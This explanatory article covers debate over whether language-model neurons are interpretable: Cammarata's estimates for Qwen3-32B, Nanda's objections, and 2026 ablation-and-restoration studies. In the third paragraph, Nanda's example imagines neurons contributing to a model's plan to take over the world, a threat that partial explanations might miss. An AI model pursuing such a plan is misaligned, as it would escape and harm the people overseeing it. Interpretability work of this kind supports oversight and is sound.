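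Cammarata's most famous counterexample is a neuron in an image network that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken this as evidence that the neuron combined the two arbitrarily, but he now thinks it detects a V shape they share. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

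Cammarata also argues that understanding a network should become easier as more of it is explained. Every neuron gets its input from other parts of the network and passes its output on to others, so each correct explanation constrains the explanations around it. Understanding the whole network may even be easier than understanding only the parts of interest. The AI newsletter thezvi quotes the steps of this argument and notes that Cammarata labels the last one, that this may be most of what interpretability needs, as highly speculative.

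Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the studies of self-repair and dormant routes, doubts that readable neurons would guarantee a complete picture. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and miss the rest. For example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires with one that represents socks. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he also finds the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose and calls the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

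The two positions are largely compatible. A network's behaviour is the combined effect of its parts, so an exact account of every neuron and connection would also determine the effects of every combination. But "detects V shapes" summarises only a neuron's strongest responses, and Nanda's objection is about what such summaries omit. Small omissions can matter in a long pathway. If a pathway has 20 neurons and each description has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 12%. Cammarata would reply that the errors are not independent, because a wrong description should conflict with the descriptions of neighbouring neurons. Such conflicts would expose many errors, but a consistent set of descriptions can still be wrong.

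The difference between labelling neurons and understanding a network also helps explain why published estimates differ so much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). This does not contradict a figure of 90% for neurons with one main job, because labelling a neuron "Colorado" does not explain what all of its connections do.

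Goodfire has since published more direct evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neuron descriptions in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Given only a neuron's description, a language model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was lenient because the comparison was with random text. In a better test, they ablated a neuron and then restored activations that the language model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the damage they considered recoverable. Unlike pruning, this experiment tests the explanation as well as the neuron, because a wrong description should reverse little of the damage.

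They also found that ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so a description of the strong activations covers most of what matters on average. An average can still hide a large effect on the rare inputs that worry Nanda. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) likewise argues that how interpretable a model looks depends on the texts used to examine it. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

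A small share of the neurons can also be a large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the group inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3% of those 286,000 could not be described, about 8,600 neurons would be unexplained on every token. The group also found that the share of active neurons kept in the model Goodfire tested rises from 7.8% to about 18% when the count includes a shared expert that Goodfire had left intact.

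Goodfire's method of restoring predicted activations could be extended to test whether a pathway is the model's reasoning. For the Dallas question, a researcher would write a description of every neuron in the proposed pathway, replace all their activations at once with values predicted from the descriptions, and ablate everything outside the pathway. She would then compare the probabilities of all the likely answers with those from the intact model, on cities and questions that weren't used to write the descriptions. This would be a much harder test than restoring one neuron at a time, because errors in the descriptions could build up from one neuron to the next and the ablated parts of the model could no longer compensate for them.
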